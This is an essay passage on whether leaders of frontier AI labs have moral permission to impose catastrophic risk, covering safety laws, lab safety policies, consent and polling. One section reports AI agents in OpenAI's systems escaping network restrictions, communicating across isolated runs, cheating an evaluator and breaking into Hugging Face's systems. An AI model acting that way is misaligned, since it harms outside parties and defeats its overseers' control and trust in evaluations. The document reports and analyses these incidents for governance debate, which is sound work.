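In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025), Ball wrote that AI was on course to spread "with very few tailored governance mechanisms". He argued that the first task was to design the process for settling problems, and compared this to writing a constitution. He proposed that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify labs that volunteered. In return, the labs would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Lawmakers have since put some of the missing governance mechanisms in place.

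California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be, and each lab chooses its own thresholds in its safety policy.

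New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It resembles the California law but gives labs only 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to oversee them. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned labs from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have come close to settling the moral question, but it was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

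The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model, so at least one body outside the companies can do more than ask, warn or publish. But its power covers only the European market, and a catastrophe would endanger people everywhere.

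American federal law has fewer rules specifically for frontier models. Anthropic's investors received 90 pages of risk factors because of securities law, and the White House accord is an agreement companies signed, not a statute. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, which makes the future of the California and New York rules less certain.

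None of these laws specifies how large a risk of catastrophe a leader may impose on outsiders, or what benefits could justify it. A lab also doesn't need a licence to train or release a model in the United States, whereas the operator of the Chalk River reactor had to satisfy Keen's commission. A leader who publishes a framework, follows it and reports every incident on time has obeyed the law, but may still have wronged the people they put at risk.

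### An old job in a new industry

A defender of lab leaders could reply that the settled institution is the market economy. Altman and Amodei are chief executives, and people have been running companies for centuries. Corporate law defines the job, courts have decided thousands of disputes about it, and nobody asks for a new theory of permissions whenever a company makes a new product. On this view, the leader of a frontier lab has whatever permissions other executives have.

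The tobacco lobbyist in Russell's article, Nick Naylor from the satirical film *Thank You for Smoking*, gives this argument some support. Naylor gets cigarettes into Hollywood films and persuades politicians not to put poison labels on the packets. His occupation has no entrance exam and no noble purpose, but Russell still treats it as legitimate because it "piggybacks" on the legitimacy of liberal markets. Naylor serves a lawful business through democratic procedures. If he can get his permissions this way, a lab leader doesn't need a settled profession of lab leadership either.

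But Russell asks readers to assume Naylor's legitimacy and does not try to prove it. Even then, Naylor's role permits little more than evasion, and Russell doubts it would permit an outright lie. Naylor also works by persuasion. His opponents can answer him, the politicians can vote for the labels anyway, and smokers can decide not to buy cigarettes. People who have never used a lab's products have no similar way to refuse the risk those products pose.

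Milton Friedman's *A Friedman doctrine* (1970) offers more to a leader who wants broad permissions. Friedman argues that an executive is an employee of the owners and should run the business as they wish, which usually means for profit, within law and custom. The theory can accommodate public benefit corporations, since Friedman accepts that people may set up a corporation for some other purpose, such as running a hospital or a school. He also says that an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires, or than the company's own interest justifies, is spending other people's money on a social cause. If the danger from AI is like pollution, a leader could claim permission to impose as much of it as the law allows, and the law currently allows a great deal.

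However, Friedman's reasons for this view don't support that conclusion. He defends the market because, ideally, all cooperation in it is voluntary and everyone who takes part benefits. Outsiders whom a lab exposes to a risk of catastrophe aren't taking part in the market for frontier models, and they can't opt out of the risk. Friedman also accepts that some matters need political decisions because unanimous agreement isn't possible. He would leave pollution to lawmakers, which is a reasonable division of labour if they have had time to set limits, but an executive can hardly rely on it where they have set none.

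Friedman's argument is even less help to a leader who says that the lab takes risks for the good of humanity. He says that executives who pursue social aims with other people's money are in effect imposing taxes and deciding how to spend them. Such an executive becomes "a public employe, a civil servant", and Friedman finds it intolerable for stockholders to choose civil servants. Anthropic's stockholders may have no complaint, because they knew about the company's public purpose when they bought their shares. Outsiders have a stronger complaint, because a leader who decides what level of danger humanity should accept in exchange for faster medical progress is making a political decision for people who never chose that leader. Friedman also rejects the excuse that urgent problems can't wait for politics. He thinks people who use it are trying to get by undemocratic means what they failed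 to get democratically.

### How far the permissions of competition extend

Joseph Heath's market failures approach to business ethics sets out more carefully which moral permissions an executive can inherit. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), Heath argues that sellers may slash prices because of the effects on other people. Price cutting leaves sellers as a group worse off, but buyers pay less, and prices show everyone what is scarce.

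The permission therefore depends on what the contest does for people outside it. Heath compares training hard for a race with taking steroids to win it. Both force rivals to follow, but training improves the spectacle and usually the athletes' health, while steroids ruin their health. The motive is the same in both cases, so he thinks rules, rather than motives, keep a competition healthy. Competition gives people, at best, "highly specific exemptions" from ordinary morality.

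Heath's example of a market that went wrong is Hungarian paprika. In 1994, shortly after Hungary privatised its food industry, doctors traced an epidemic of lead poisoning to manufacturers who were grinding old paint into the spice to improve its colour. Once some firms did it, others had to copy them to keep their customers. Officials eventually ordered shops across the country to take all paprika off their shelves. No manufacturer could have defended the paint as normal competition, because it worked only by exploiting customers' ignorance. A lab that protects its sales by keeping quiet about a dangerous capability is in much the same position, except that the people in danger may not be its customers.

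A review of Heath's later book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* lists the rules he derives from this approach. Firms should minimise the costs they impose on third parties, reduce differences in information and avoid putting up barriers to new competitors. They should also not oppose regulation that would correct market imperfections. All of these rules would restrict a lab leader. The duty not to oppose regulation applies before any law exists, so a leader who lobbied against sensible limits on catastrophic risk could not then use the lack of such limits as a defence.

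Under Heath's approach, the benefits of a contest as a whole do not excuse every way of winning it, even if frontier AI benefits the public so much that the competition is healthy despite the danger. Figure skating gives pleasure to millions of people, but that did not permit Tonya Harding's associates to attack her rival Nancy Kerrigan in 1994. Competing by selling a better or cheaper model produces the public benefits, while skipping a safety test produces them only a little sooner and leaves other people with more of the risk.

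Heath suggests that people often mistake the market for a moral free-for-all because the law already forbids the worst ways of competing. An executive in a well-regulated industry can aim for profit and rarely do anything terrible. This matters for the inheritance argument because the familiar permissions of a chief executive developed alongside laws on fraud, product safety and pollution. Such laws are thin for catastrophic risk from AI, so the chief executive of a frontier lab inherits the permissions without the limits that made them acceptable.

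Critics have attacked Heath from two directions. Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, think he permits too much. They imagine Ann, who has no savings and grows red apples in a perfectly competitive market. When blue apples come into fashion, the price of red ones collapses, and Ann starves while her competitor Bob does well. Because the harm reached Ann through prices, the market has not failed in the economist's sense, and Heath's rules give no reason to object. Endörfer and Larue think the severity of the harm is a strong reason against the transactions that cause it. A translator who loses all their work to a cheap AI model is in Ann's position. On Heath's view a lab leader may cause that loss, but if Endörfer and Larue are right, the permission is weaker when the loss is devastating.

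In *Reconciling Traditional Morality and the Morality of Competition*, Baily (2024) argues that Heath fails to show that competition has a separate morality, and that ordinary morality can account for competitive behaviour. If so, a chief executive needs no special permission from their role to undercut a rival, because a private person such as the rich recluse could do the same without wronging anybody.

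### What a lab leader inherits

A lab leader therefore has the ordinary freedoms of running a business. They may seek a profit, undercut rivals, turn customers away, keep a training method secret and prefer the company's projects to worthier causes. Some of these may be permissions that come with the role and others may be things anyone could do, but the leader has them either way. The leader is probably also free to put people out of work by charging lower prices, although this becomes harder to defend as the job losses grow.

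Leading a frontier lab does not in itself bring the moral permissions that would matter most. The chief executive of a chemical company may not store explosives beside a town without telling the residents, even if the job is long established and the company badly needs the space. For the same reason, a lab leader does not inherit permission to expose outsiders to a catastrophe, release a system that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, let tests affect other people's computers or hide a danger from those it threatens. Each of these acts places a serious burden on people who are not competing with the lab, or exploits their ignorance.

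## Whether leaders can grant themselves permissions by writing their own rules

No law sets how large a risk of catastrophe a lab leader may accept, but the labs have written their own rules about this. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar ones. A leader might argue that these rules substitute for a law, and that outsiders have no complaint about the remaining risk because the lab has publicly set a limit and kept to it.

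### Binding oneself and releasing oneself

If Maya promises her neighbour to keep her dog off his vegetable beds, she gives herself a new duty that only he can release her from, even if she later decides the promise was a mistake. He is also entitled to clean water, though she never promised him that. If she adopted a personal rule against poisoning more than one well a year, the rule would not entitle her to poison his.

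People can give themselves new duties just by declaring them, but they can't release themselves from duties they owe to others. If this asymmetry holds generally, a lab's policy can add to its leader's obligations but can't permit the leader to breach duties owed to people outside the lab.

People can gain permissions from commitments they choose, but these commitments displace duties to help people much more easily than duties not to harm them. A nurse who has agreed to work a night shift may refuse a friend the favour of a ride to the airport, but the shift would not permit the nurse to run over a cyclist on the way to the hospital. Similarly, a leader who has pledged the lab's spare computing power to safety research may turn down a charity that wants to use it, but the pledge has no bearing on whether the lab may endanger people.

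Warnings can also change what other people may complain about. A farmer who puts up a sign warning of a bull has some defence against a trespasser who ignores it, because the trespasser could have gone round the field. The same sign on the only footpath to the village would be a poor defence. Outsiders can read a lab's published policy, but they cannot avoid the risk it describes.

The hardest case is a rule that does reduce the danger. If a lab's safeguards make releasing a model no more dangerous than careful driving, the release may wrong nobody. But then the low risk is what makes the release permissible, so the rich recluse could also permissibly release the same model with the same safeguards. A lab that followed its policy exactly but left the danger high would gain no permission by doing so.

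Leaders who write their own rules may not even be bound by them. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that nobody can have an obligation to himself alone, because anyone who can bind himself can also release himself. If a safety policy is only a promise the company made to itself, its leaders can drop it whenever they like. It binds them only if someone else is entitled to have them follow it, such as employees who took the job because of it or officials who relied on it when deciding what to regulate.

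### How Anthropic rewrote its limits

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". In the original, Anthropic promised to adopt stricter safeguards if a model reached certain capabilities, such as being able to give serious help with biological weapons. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level.

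Anthropic revised the policy seven times between March 2025 and July 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the company's explanation of the February 2026 rewrite show the main changes:

| Version | Removed or loosened | Added or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below | Threshold for helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states; separate thresholds for two degrees of automated AI research |
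| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Protection of models against theft by sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Commitment to hold models back, whatever other companies did, until safeguards made the risk acceptable | Public safety goals; a risk report every three to six months; outside review in some cases |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | | Clearer threshold for automated research; statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
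| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | | Power for the company's trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Access to fully unredacted risk reports for all staff with regular clearance (now at least 200 employees) | Duty to disclose that a public report has redactions |

The record is mixed, and some of the loosening had sensible reasons. Version 2.2 weakened a security standard in the same month that Anthropic first applied it, which looks bad. Anthropic said the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, so the few employees who could steal a model made little difference to the risk.

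Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made the largest changes. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards required at later levels. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures on its own. It also states explicitly that its published safety goals are not "hard commitments".

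The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, propose changes to it, and the board approves those changes in consultation with the trust. The same two people make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is good enough and what to do with the models it covers, and they tell the board and the trust afterwards. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. This requirement is a real check on the chief executive, but everyone who applies it holds a position in the company's structure, and no one with comparable authority represents outsiders.

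Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post published the same day. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He concedes that people easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. He also thinks the old version had begun to do harm. Its higher levels seemed to require security against state-backed attackers, and he saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, while other developers continued.

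Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thanks Anthropic for admitting the change in advance but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, which will make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. The research organisation GovAI is more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, though its researchers worry that other labs will use the change as an excuse.

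Both sides have a point about the promise. Someone who offers to lend a friend a car on Saturday "unless my plans change" may change their plans, but owes the friend some notice. They owe more than their literal words suggest if they see that the friend has stopped looking for another car and say nothing. Karnofsky's concession therefore matters. But the dispute is only about how much obligation the old policy created. Even if he is right and Anthropic was free to withdraw all of it, dropping a promise doesn't remove the duties that existed before it. The company would still owe outsiders whatever anyone owes the people they endanger, as it did before September 2023.

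### OpenAI's rules and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI's equivalent is its *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025. It requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and also during development if the capability is "Critical". The 2025 revision dropped persuasion from the list of tracked dangers. It also allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledged doing so. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to use, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI (2026) added a separate framework in May 2026 for complying with Californian and European law, but kept the older one as its foundation.

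The framework's first serious test came that summer. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's training and testing systems got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built another board within days. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

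OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It cut off risky work from the internet and extended its automated monitoring, which adds roughly a fifth to the computing power used by the work it covers. Under the new procedure, staff who receive an alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the run immediately, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI puts this slightly less strongly, saying the teams "are expected to" pause.

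*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company also held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

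The pauses are good evidence that a lab can make real sacrifices to restrain itself, but much weaker evidence that outsiders could use its rules to tell when the restraint should end. OpenAI decided when to stop, how much safety was enough and when to start again, all while rewriting the standard. In August it said that the danger called for a broader approach than the existing framework. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier run of this kind, while the company was still working on a framework for putting this into practice. The operator of the Chalk River reactor may have been just as confident in its safeguards, but its confidence did not satisfy the legal requirements for a restart.

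It is also unclear whether OpenAI's executives ignored their own staff before the summer, as a New York Times report cited by Basu suggests. Rosenbacke and colleagues instead describe engineers who noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. Both accounts could be true of different people. The difference affects how much to blame the leaders, because ignoring a warning is harder to excuse than misreading a signal, but it doesn't change Hugging Face's complaint.

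On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) set out the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says an investigation found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers reject this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

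These public statements don't settle who is right. A company has to be able to protect secrets, some of which would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and well-meaning researchers can mishandle them. But OpenAI wrote the confidentiality policy, investigated the alleged breach and chose the penalty, whereas Belge had to answer to people outside his firm.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Amodei and Altman each committed their companies to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. The White House accord also took up this idea in general terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff had this access, and compared them to the bank examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights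 to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) sets out OpenAI's terms. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR has already shown that an evaluator can be blunt. In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Its best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed, which readers could not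 have learned any other way.

None of these evaluators can stop a training run or a release. Comparing them to bank examiners therefore overstates their power, because an examiner works for a public authority that can restrict what the bank does or close it. METR's staff may sit in the same building and read the same documents, but if Anthropic's leaders disagree with them, METR can only publish.

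Evaluators solve part of the problem with the one-in-a-thousand release, in which nobody outside the lab knew about the danger. If METR had seen the testers' report, the leader would no longer be the only person able to consider outsiders' interests. A favourable report from METR would be evidence that the risk was low, but it would not be a permission. If METR were wrong, the people in danger could say that they had never appointed it to accept the risk for them.

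### A duty to change the role

If the leader's role is defective, the leader may have a duty to mend it. The philosopher Stephanie Collins develops this idea for roles inside organisations in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*. She separates the demands that other people impose on someone in a role from the demands that follow from the role's underlying purpose. For example, a bank might tell a financial adviser to push clients into high-risk investments. The adviser's underlying job is to give sound advice, because the bank exists to provide satisfactory financial services. The instruction conflicts with that purpose, so the role itself obliges the adviser to challenge it, and protesting, or in extreme cases going public, is part of doing the job properly.

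Collins takes an organisation's purpose to be whatever it could not lose without becoming a different organisation, which may not be what its executives say it is. She admits that people will often disagree about it. One objection is that some companies may exist purely to make money, so their purpose would support the bad instruction. Collins replies that the pursuit of profit deserves obedience only within a wider system that forbids violating basic rights, and that those limits then become part of the job. She doubts that members of an organisation incapable of moral reasoning, as some criminal ones may be, would have any reason to perform their roles.

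The account applies especially strongly to lab leaders. Collins is sympathetic to ordinary employees who follow instructions, because in a large organisation they can't know what everyone else is doing and often have good reason to trust the system. A chief executive can see much more of the system and can change it. If OpenAI exists to benefit everyone, and investors or rivals press its leader to take a risk that outsiders could not reasonably be asked to bear, the leader has an obligation to push back. That obligation may include giving up the power to judge their own case. Karnofsky could use the same account to defend rewriting Anthropic's policy, since he believed the old rules were getting in the way of their purpose. Whether he was right would depend on how the new rules affected safety.

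The three researchers' case also looks different on Collins's view. If Korbak's account is accurate, the confidentiality policy was an imposed demand, and being frank with METR may have been closer to the purpose of a safety researcher's job. But Collins leaves open what form a challenge should take, so her view would not automatically excuse a careless disclosure.

A leader could argue that the duty to change the role gives them permission to stay and carry on as usual in the meantime, since change takes time and only someone who holds the role can change it from within. This is a reasonable argument for staying, but not for carrying on as usual. An adviser who is campaigning against the bank's sales targets may not keep selling ruinous investments until the campaign succeeds. People can stay in a job to reform it without doing everything the job currently requires, especially if they have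 the power to change those requirements.

### The founder's argument

A defender of the labs can reply that this standard would have condemned nearly every founder in history. The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 had instructions to revise the Articles of Confederation, and any amendment required the agreement of all thirteen states. Instead they drafted a new constitution that would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had approved it, which they had no authority to do under the existing rules. State conventions then ratified the document, and few people now think that American officials lack authority because of how it began. On this view, somebody has to act before there are rules to act under, and lab leaders are founders whose self-written policies are the first draft of an institution that the public can adopt later.

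Anthropic says voluntary policies like its own helped shape the laws in California, New York and the European Union that now require labs to publish safety frameworks. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older control mechanisms and found that almost all began with a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others.

These examples support self-made obligations much better than self-made permissions. The mechanisms that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, such as the football referee, the second signature on a payment and the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line, all limit what somebody may do. Nobody needs a public mandate to limit themselves. The laws that grew out of the labs' policies adopted the practice of having a safety framework, but they did not approve the level of risk that the labs had been running.

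The Philadelphia delegates also waited for approval. Their constitution had no force until the conventions ratified it, so until then they had imposed little more than a proposal. A lab that releases a dangerous model imposes the danger at once and leaves the public to debate it afterwards. The American ratification was still badly incomplete. Enslaved people had no vote on a document that protected slavery, and other people's approval could not release anyone from what they owed to those who were enslaved.

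Later approval can sometimes authorize an earlier act. If a friend buys a rug at an auction in your name without asking, you can adopt the purchase when you hear of it, and the law of agency will treat the friend as having had your authority from the start. You can do this because the claim you are giving up is your own. But you have to know the important facts, and your approval can't take away rights that somebody else acquired in the meantime.

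Suppose a lab releases a model in 2026 with a one-in-a-thousand risk of mass casualties. Nothing goes wrong, and in 2030 the public learns all the facts and votes to approve the release. Those who vote in favour can give up their own complaints, so the leader no longer owes them an apology. The vote may also give the role authority from then on. But it is much harder to see how the vote could have made the release permissible in 2026, when the leader could at most forecast the result. Those who approve also can't give up complaints on behalf of people who voted against or who died before the vote.

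The vote would also take place only if the gamble had succeeded. If it had failed, 100,000 of the people with the strongest complaint would be dead, and after an extinction nobody would be left to refuse. A leader who counts on ratification is therefore counting on the favourable outcome that was in doubt. In "Moral Luck", the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to pursue his art. Williams argued that if anything could justify the choice, only success could, but he added that even a successful painter might be unable to justify himself to the people he had left behind.

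## Whether the public has endorsed the role

Approval before an act avoids most of these problems, because everyone at risk is still alive to refuse and the leader doesn't have to guess their answer. If the public had already authorised lab leaders to decide how much danger everyone should live with, the leaders would have a far better claim to a role permission than a company policy can give them.

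A surgeon who operates on a consenting patient commits no assault, because the patient has waived a claim that was theirs to waive. People outside an AI lab can't each consent to a new model, so someone would have to decide for them, as a legislature does when it chooses which houses will lie under a flight path.

### Taxes, barbecues and poker

In "Ruthlessness in Public Life" (1978), the philosopher Thomas Nagel asks why officials may do things that would be crimes if private people did them. A poor man who takes a rich man's money at gunpoint commits robbery, but a government may tax the rich man's salary, under threat of prison, to pay for the poor man's food and medical care. Nagel thinks the tax is legitimate because an institution designed to produce certain results imposes it impersonally, while the robber picks a victim.

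Officials may give more weight to overall results than private persons may, but they must also be more impartial, so a minister may not steer a contract to a cousin. In much of the essay, written soon after the Vietnam War, Nagel warns that holding office makes people feel less responsible than they are. A lab leader who claims an official's latitude has accepted few of an official's restrictions, and may own a large stake in the company whose risks they are judging.

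Nagel's explanation depends more on how the institution works than on anyone's consent. But taxation is impersonal partly because a legislature sets the rates in public and can change them. Taxpayers who dislike a tax can appeal their tax bill and vote against the party that raised it, while people who dislike a lab's decision about risk have no way to appeal it or vote against those who made it.

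Customs can also bind people who never promised each other anything. Valentini, in *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, argues that a norm binds people when enough people are firmly committed to it as a standard of behaviour and it doesn't conflict with morality. Ignoring the norm then shows disrespect for the people committed to it. In one of Valentini's cases, some campers go out for the day, and the Rossi family in the next tent uses the campers' grill for a feast, then puts everything back. The campers lose nothing and never notice, but the Rossis have still wronged them slightly, because people accept a rule against using each other's property without asking. Outsiders may likewise never notice a dangerous release that turns out well, but unlike the Rossis' feast, the release puts people in danger.

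Valentini's theory explains obligations, so it could help a lab leader only by showing that outsiders are obliged to put up with the leader's decisions. That would require a widely accepted norm that leaders of these companies decide how much risk is tolerable. Such a norm may exist inside the labs, but norms belong to particular places and groups (Valentini observes that people queue for buses in Britain and not in Italy), and most of the people in danger have nothing to do with the labs. Even a worldwide norm would lack moral force if it allowed something that was wrong on other grounds.

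Expecting to be treated in a certain way is also different from agreeing to it. A tenant whose landlord has kept every previous tenant's deposit may well expect to lose their own, but hasn't agreed to. Applbaum uses this distinction to answer arguments like the one the business writer Albert Carr made in 1968. Carr defended bluffing in business by comparing it to poker, in which nobody can complain of being deceived because everybody expects it. But poker players have agreed to the bluffing, because they chose to sit down and can leave the table. Lab leaders have warned of catastrophe so often that many people now expect some kind of disaster, but the warnings haven't given anyone a way to opt out of the risk.

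### What customers, investors and silence can authorise

More than a billion people use AI, but by using it they can accept risks only for themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a tax return, knowing that it makes mistakes, has little ground for complaint when it makes one. But users can't accept risks on behalf of others, just as a customer in a fireworks shop who accepts the risk of burning their own hand can't also accept the risk to a neighbour's roof. Even if two billion people used AI, about six billion others would not have accepted any of its risks.

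Use is also weak evidence that users accept the catastrophic risk. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, people who had cancelled their subscriptions would be in as much danger as those who hadn't, so even someone terrified of AI has no safety reason to stop using it. Valentini distinguishes norms from mere habits, such as Italians' fondness for pasta, which nobody treats as a requirement. Using a chatbot is a habit in this sense, and it doesn't commit the user to any view about who should run the company.

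Investors have put vast sums into frontier AI labs. Basu reports that Anthropic's prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Investors can accept the risk of losing their money and perhaps, having read the warnings, the risk to their own lives. They also stand to profit enormously if things go well. But they have no authority to accept the risk of catastrophe for a farmer in Bangladesh, who faces it without owning any shares. Altman has said that OpenAI will delay selling shares to the public until it can "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he sees investors as a possible source of pressure as well as approval.

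A leader could point out that legislatures are free to ban frontier training and haven't done so. But silence amounts to consent only in some circumstances. Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), describes a chairman who tells the board that he is moving a meeting and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody speaks, the members have consented, because they know he is asking, have time to answer and would lose almost nothing by objecting. Nobody has put a question like this to the outsiders. A lone citizen who wants a ban would have to organise a political movement, and most of the people at risk can't vote in the country where the main labs are.

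All 50 American states considered AI bills in 2025, and 38 adopted some measure, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*. That summer, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a federal bill. Amodei had opposed the moratorium in the New York Times.

The industry has also spent heavily to influence legislators. OpenAI's investors have backed super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favours regulation. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes Alex Bores, who lost a race for Congress in New York, as a top target of the industry. People are entitled to campaign for the laws they want, but if a company's backers help defeat the candidates who would regulate it, its leader can't treat the lack of regulation as a sign of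 public approval.

### What Americans tell pollsters

A poll can show whether a leader has the public endorsement they claim, but it can't authorise anything, because the people sampled have no power to bind everyone else.

The AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 American adults about AI on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing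 with China.

Other polls asked directly about the trade-off between caution and staying ahead of China, because politicians who oppose strict rules often cite it. In a Fox News survey of registered voters, eight in ten favoured a careful approach to manage the risks and two in ten favoured moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Change Research put a similar choice to 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026, and a majority preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

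Most Americans also think their government has done too little. In a national survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% said so, and only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade. In another Fox News poll, from May 2026, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In a Harris survey for a Harvard centre, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). Most voters in an October Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

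The survey whose questions come closest to the role itself is also the least neutral. An organisation that Bores had just launched commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters in September 2026. Gold reports that voters of both parties thought the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI development. Few people would side with billionaires when the question is worded that way. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about, so many of them may not have thought about it for long.

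None of these findings shows that Americans want the labs to shut. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, reporting a poll from the same month, found that they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A lab leader can fairly take this as support for somebody doing the work, but not for the leader deciding how dangerous the work may be.

### People who have said no

Some people have gone further and objected publicly. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and public figures as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. In a poll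 of 2,000 American adults that the institute commissioned, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported the fast, largely unregulated development then under way.

The signatories were self-selected, and a petition has no more authority than a poll. But anyone who infers consent from silence has to exclude these people, since they have refused publicly and under their own names. The statement's second condition also demands public endorsement in almost the sense used here, though it doesn't define how much buy-in would be enough or whose it would have to be.

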